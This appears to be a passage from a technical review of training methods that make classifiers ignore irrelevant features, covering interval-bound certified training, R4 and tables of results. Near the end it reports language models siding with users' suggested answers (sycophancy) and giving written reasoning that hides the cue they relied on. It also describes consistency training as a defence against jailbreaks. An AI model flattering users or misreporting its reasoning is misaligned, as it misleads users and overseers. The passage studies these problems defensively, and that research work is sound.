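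A mask does not improve this ratio. With random weights, leaving the relevant features fixed shrinks the exact interval and the calculated one in the same proportion. (This step is not in the paper.)

The gradient intervals in Cert-R4, the version of R4 that uses interval bounds, loosen for a different reason: some relu units have input intervals that contain zero. Wider intervals in the forward pass create more of these units. In a purely linear network, the gradient intervals are exact at any depth because the gradient is a product of fixed weights.

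### Tight bounds cost accuracy

Training with IBP makes the bounds much tighter, as Gowal and colleagues had observed, but only by restricting what the network can compute. In a linear network with one hidden layer and no zero weights, the bounds are exact only if the signs of the inputs' effects on the outputs follow a certain pattern. If two pixels both raise the score of one class, and the first also raises the score of a second class, then the second pixel must raise that score too. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

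Mao and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by training with interval bounds on CIFAR-10, using a four-layer network and perturbing every pixel. SABR, described below, applies interval bounds to only a small part of the region of permitted perturbations.

| Training method | Accuracy, radius 2/255 | Tightness | Accuracy, radius 8/255 | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search (PGD) | 81.2% | 0.001 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
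| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

The accuracies are for unaltered images. At the larger radius, IBP's bounds are nearly exact, but its accuracy is 27 points lower than that of adversarial search.

Masks could reduce this problem, because the bounds only have to be tight for the masked features. The benefit is probably small if the mask moves from example to example. In the half-image Decoy-MNIST, each pixel is masked in about half the images, so training constrains nearly all the weights in the same way.

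Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and measured the share of training images each could classify with a guarantee. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should be able to fit more. Making a seven-layer network wider, up to 16 times as wide, kept raising the share, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A developer who needs a larger network for IBP should therefore widen it before adding layers.

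### How small does the network have to be?

Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, but do not expect depth to be a problem for PGD-Ex. Their limit seems too strict. They do not test it by varying the depth, and their own network for skin and leaf images had seven layers. On the skin images, IBP-Ex matched PGD-Ex in worst-group accuracy. The networks of Mao and colleagues also did best with seven layers.

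Ghitu and colleagues varied the size of their networks. For Decoy-MNIST, they started with the network from their main comparison, which has one hidden layer of 512 units, and added layers of the same width. For Decoy-DERM, they started with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and added or removed one layer of each type at a time. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4, which use sampling and gradient search, performed better across these sizes than IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty. Their worst-group accuracy was 40 points higher in some cases, such as the three-layer network on Decoy-MNIST.

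Cert-R4, the best method in the main comparison on both datasets, lost accuracy quickly when the architecture changed. Its certified gradient width stayed close to zero, so training still produced a stable gradient, as intended. This combination is what one would expect if the constraint had become too strong.

Loose bounds may not be the only cause. Ghitu and colleagues tuned Cert-R4 for the original architecture, and they suggest that it needs new settings whenever the architecture changes. Retuning the radius and penalty strength at each model size would separate the two explanations. Ghitu and colleagues also propose relaxing the guarantee during training, which agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that very tight bounds are usually unnecessary for robustness.

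### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

*Certified training* means training a network so that a program can prove its predictions correct for every permitted perturbation. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods still have IBP at their core. Most now combine it with adversarial search, in one of two ways:

- *SABR* uses a PGD search to find a damaging point and then calculates interval bounds for a small box around it, instead of for the whole permitted region.
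- *MTL-IBP* calculates both the loss L_adv at the point that PGD finds and the worst-case loss L_IBP from interval bounds, and minimises α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv.

Both give up the guarantee during training in exchange for less restriction, and a separate program looks for proofs afterwards.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares these methods with the same tuning budget for each. The standard network has seven layers, and the hardest dataset is Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the share of images with a prediction proven correct.

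| Ordinary / certified accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

These results are for selected settings, since each method can trade one kind of accuracy for the other. The mixed methods are clearly better at the small radii. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP also improved on the 36.0% and 27.7% it had reached in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark.

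Progress at a radius of 8/255 has been small. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 test images in 2018, and the figures in the table are only two to three points higher. Even these gains are uncertain, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field. When they tuned on separate validation images, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse.

Networks and datasets have not grown much either. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained a wide residual network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They certified 6.1% of the images at a radius of 1/255, while random guessing would label 0.1% correctly. The deepest network in the 2026 comparison has nine layers.

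None of the studies discussed here combines the mixed methods with masks. The change would be simple, since multiplying every perturbation by the mask turns MTL-IBP into a weighted sum of the IBP-Ex and PGD-Ex losses. SABR could be even more useful. Removing a patch takes a large perturbation, and a single box covering it gives loose bounds. SABR could search the full range of the perturbation while keeping the box small. Mao and colleagues found that how much the network is restricted depends mainly on the size of the box, not on the search radius.

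The certified accuracies do not indicate how well this would work, because they come from perturbing every pixel. At a large radius, that can destroy the object as well as the background, whereas a mask leaves the object intact. A developer who only wants the model to ignore a patch can also skip the proofs, which took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours of computing for MTL-IBP on one benchmark.

Ghitu and colleagues suggest replacing IBP with a tighter method such as CROWN, which bounds the output with linear functions of the input instead of constants. However, Mao and colleagues cite work by Jovanović and colleagues (2022) showing that tighter bounds can make the optimisation harder. In the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, a hybrid of CROWN and IBP clearly beat plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 but not at 8/255.

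### ResNet-18 on everyday photographs

The largest image network in the R4 experiments is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for six classes of Salient ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy and its relative core sensitivity (RCS).

| Salient ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 95.5% | 51.6 |
| Gradient penalty, averaged over noisy copies | 96.4% | 53.4 |
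| Rand-R4 | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 99.1% | 68.5 |

Adv-R4 raised RCS by 20 points without losing accuracy, while the gradient penalty raised it by only three points and lost accuracy. The ranking of the R4 versions is less certain, because Ghitu and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs and probably used only 112 test images. A network that makes 26 errors with noise on the relevant region and 6 with noise on the irrelevant one has an RCS of 62.5. With 27 and 5 errors, its RCS is 68.8, so one image in each test could account for the whole difference between Rand-R4 and Adv-R4.

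The comparison also omits PGD-Ex, which reached an RCS of 65.0 when combined with a gradient penalty in a similar test by Heo and colleagues. R4's advantage over that combination may therefore be small or nonexistent.

Ghitu and colleagues say they show that all three R4 versions scale to models as large as ResNet-18 and BERT, but they report no Cert-R4 or IBP-Ex results for either model and do not explain why. One obstacle to using Cert-R4 on ResNet-18 is that its method for bounding gradients does not cover batch normalisation, which the network uses throughout. Certified training with IBP handles batch normalisation, so the more likely problem for IBP-Ex is loose bounds.

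### When the input is words

Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training (768 numbers in BERT). The model is a smooth function of these numbers, so it has a gradient with respect to them.

To apply the gradient penalty, Ghitu and colleagues find the irrelevant tokens in a review, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings, and add its length to the loss. But the slope at one word's embedding may be a poor predictor of another word's effect. Nearly all the points between two embeddings correspond to no word, so the model never receives them as inputs. As in the clip model, the output can be flat at both "spielberg" and "jonah" and still differ greatly between the two words.

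R4 therefore replaces the neighbourhood with substitutions from a list of known irrelevant words:

- *Rand-R4* swaps a chosen percentage of the irrelevant tokens for random words from the list. It repeats this several times and keeps the largest value of each component of the gradient.
- *Adv-R4* goes through the irrelevant tokens in order. For each one, it tries the words on the list and keeps the one that gives the largest gradient, then moves to the next token. This resembles a known method for finding prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

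The search is greedy, so it can miss the worst combination. With three irrelevant tokens and a list of 50 words, it tries 150 substitutions out of 125,000 possible combinations. The list, rather than a radius, determines what the training covers. The model can still use an irrelevant word as a shortcut if that word is not on the list.

Substitution also helps when the model is so confident that the gradient of its loss is close to zero. Suppose a model gives a positive review a score of z = 10 because it contains "spielberg", and would give it −10 with "jonah" instead. With the usual two-class loss, the slope with respect to z is almost zero for the original review and almost −1 after the swap. If the score is equally steep in the embedding at both words, the gradient is about 22,000 times larger after the swap, and the penalty can no longer miss the shortcut. (This example is not from the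 paper.)

### BERT on film reviews

Ghitu and colleagues tested these versions on Decoy-IMDB, where a planted name reveals the sentiment of each training review but not of the test reviews.

| Decoy-IMDB, BERT | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50.0 ± 0.0% | 0.1 ± 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4 ± 2.3% | 64.7 ± 19.7% |
| Gradient penalty, averaged over altered copies | 74.0 ± 3.8% | 68.6 ± 25.3% |
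| Rand-R4 | 78.2 ± 3.6% | 74.0 ± 5.4% |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 ± 2.7% | 83.0 ± 12.3% |

All the treatments help a great deal. Adv-R4's worst-group accuracy is 18 points higher than the gradient penalty's, but the results vary so much between runs that this lead is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming three runs. Average accuracy varies much less between runs, and Adv-R4's 15-point lead on that measure is more than seven times its standard error.

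The comparison omits a simpler method, perturbation training for words. After a substitution, this would train BERT to predict the review's original label instead of penalising the gradient. On Decoy-IMDB, replacing each planted name with one of the two names, chosen at random, would completely break the link between name and label. R4 would need to do at least as well to justify its extra computation. The results also lack a BERT trained on reviews without planted names, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy Adv-R4 recovers.

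### Cues in a prompt

Chatbots have shortcuts too. If a user says which answer they think is right, a language model often agrees, and it may then produce reasoning to support that answer. The tendency to side with the user is called *sycophancy*. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model to ignore such cues in three steps:

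1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without any cue.
2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. They choose the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes correct.
3. They train the model to respond to the question with the cue as it did to the question without it.

The method uses paired inputs instead of masks or bounds. As in masked perturbation training, the irrelevant part of the input changes while the target stays the same. But the target is the model's own earlier answer rather than a correct label, so the method can be used where nobody knows the right answer, although it also trains the model to repeat its mistakes. The method doesn't search for the most misleading cue, so the training covers only the wordings that the researchers supply.

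They used it to train GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, on 10,000 pairs with one kind of cue, the user's suggestion. They then tested the model on new tasks with that cue and eight others. They measured the *biased reasoning rate*, which for most cues is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. A control model received the same amount of training on its own answers to prompts without cues.

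| Biased reasoning rate | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square beside an answer | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
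| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The black square is the feature most similar to the coloured patch. It appears beside the correct answer in every example in the prompt, but beside a wrong answer in the question itself. Training on users' suggestions more than halved its effect, though the control accounts for nearly 60% of that reduction.

Transfer to untrained cues is useful because developers cannot list every cue in advance, but it is uneven. Chua and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the order of two answers did not improve because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. A mask would fail for the same reason. Training on pairs of prompts with the answers swapped could still work, but the researchers did not try it. Transfer also depends on the variety of the training cues. The average reduction on untrained cues was 37% with many paraphrases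 and 20% with a single wording.

The experiment also shows that a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what the model relies on. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue, and for most kinds of cue the reasoning never mentioned the cue.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) extends the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safeguards. The wrapping is the irrelevant part, so the model should refuse as it would without it. The paper compares training for the same output with training for the same internal activations, which is similar to Tao and Shokri's second stage for images. Matching outputs defended better against jailbreaks, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests, so it may be preferable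 where excessive refusals are the main concern. Both methods can take their targets from the current model, which avoids teaching it outdated answers written for an earlier one.

### Length and style in reward models

A *reward model* scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. It learns from pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher even when they are no better.

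Length and style belong to the whole answer, so there are no particular tokens to mask. Paired inputs are a natural alternative. A developer could take two versions of an answer that differ only in length and label one of them as preferred at random. If d is the difference between their scores, the average loss on such pairs is

½ log(1 + e^(−d)) + ½ log(1 + e^d)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal (d = 0), and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore pushes the scores together without a gradient penalty or interval bounds. None of the studies discussed here tests this on a reward model.

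Making the pairs is the hard part, because a longer version usually contains more information, and a program that rewrites answers may change their quality along with their length. Training on such pairs would teach the reward model to ignore quality as well as length, just as an enlarged mask suppresses relevant features. Automatic edits can also leave the irrelevant feature in place, as they often did in Alavi's image experiments.
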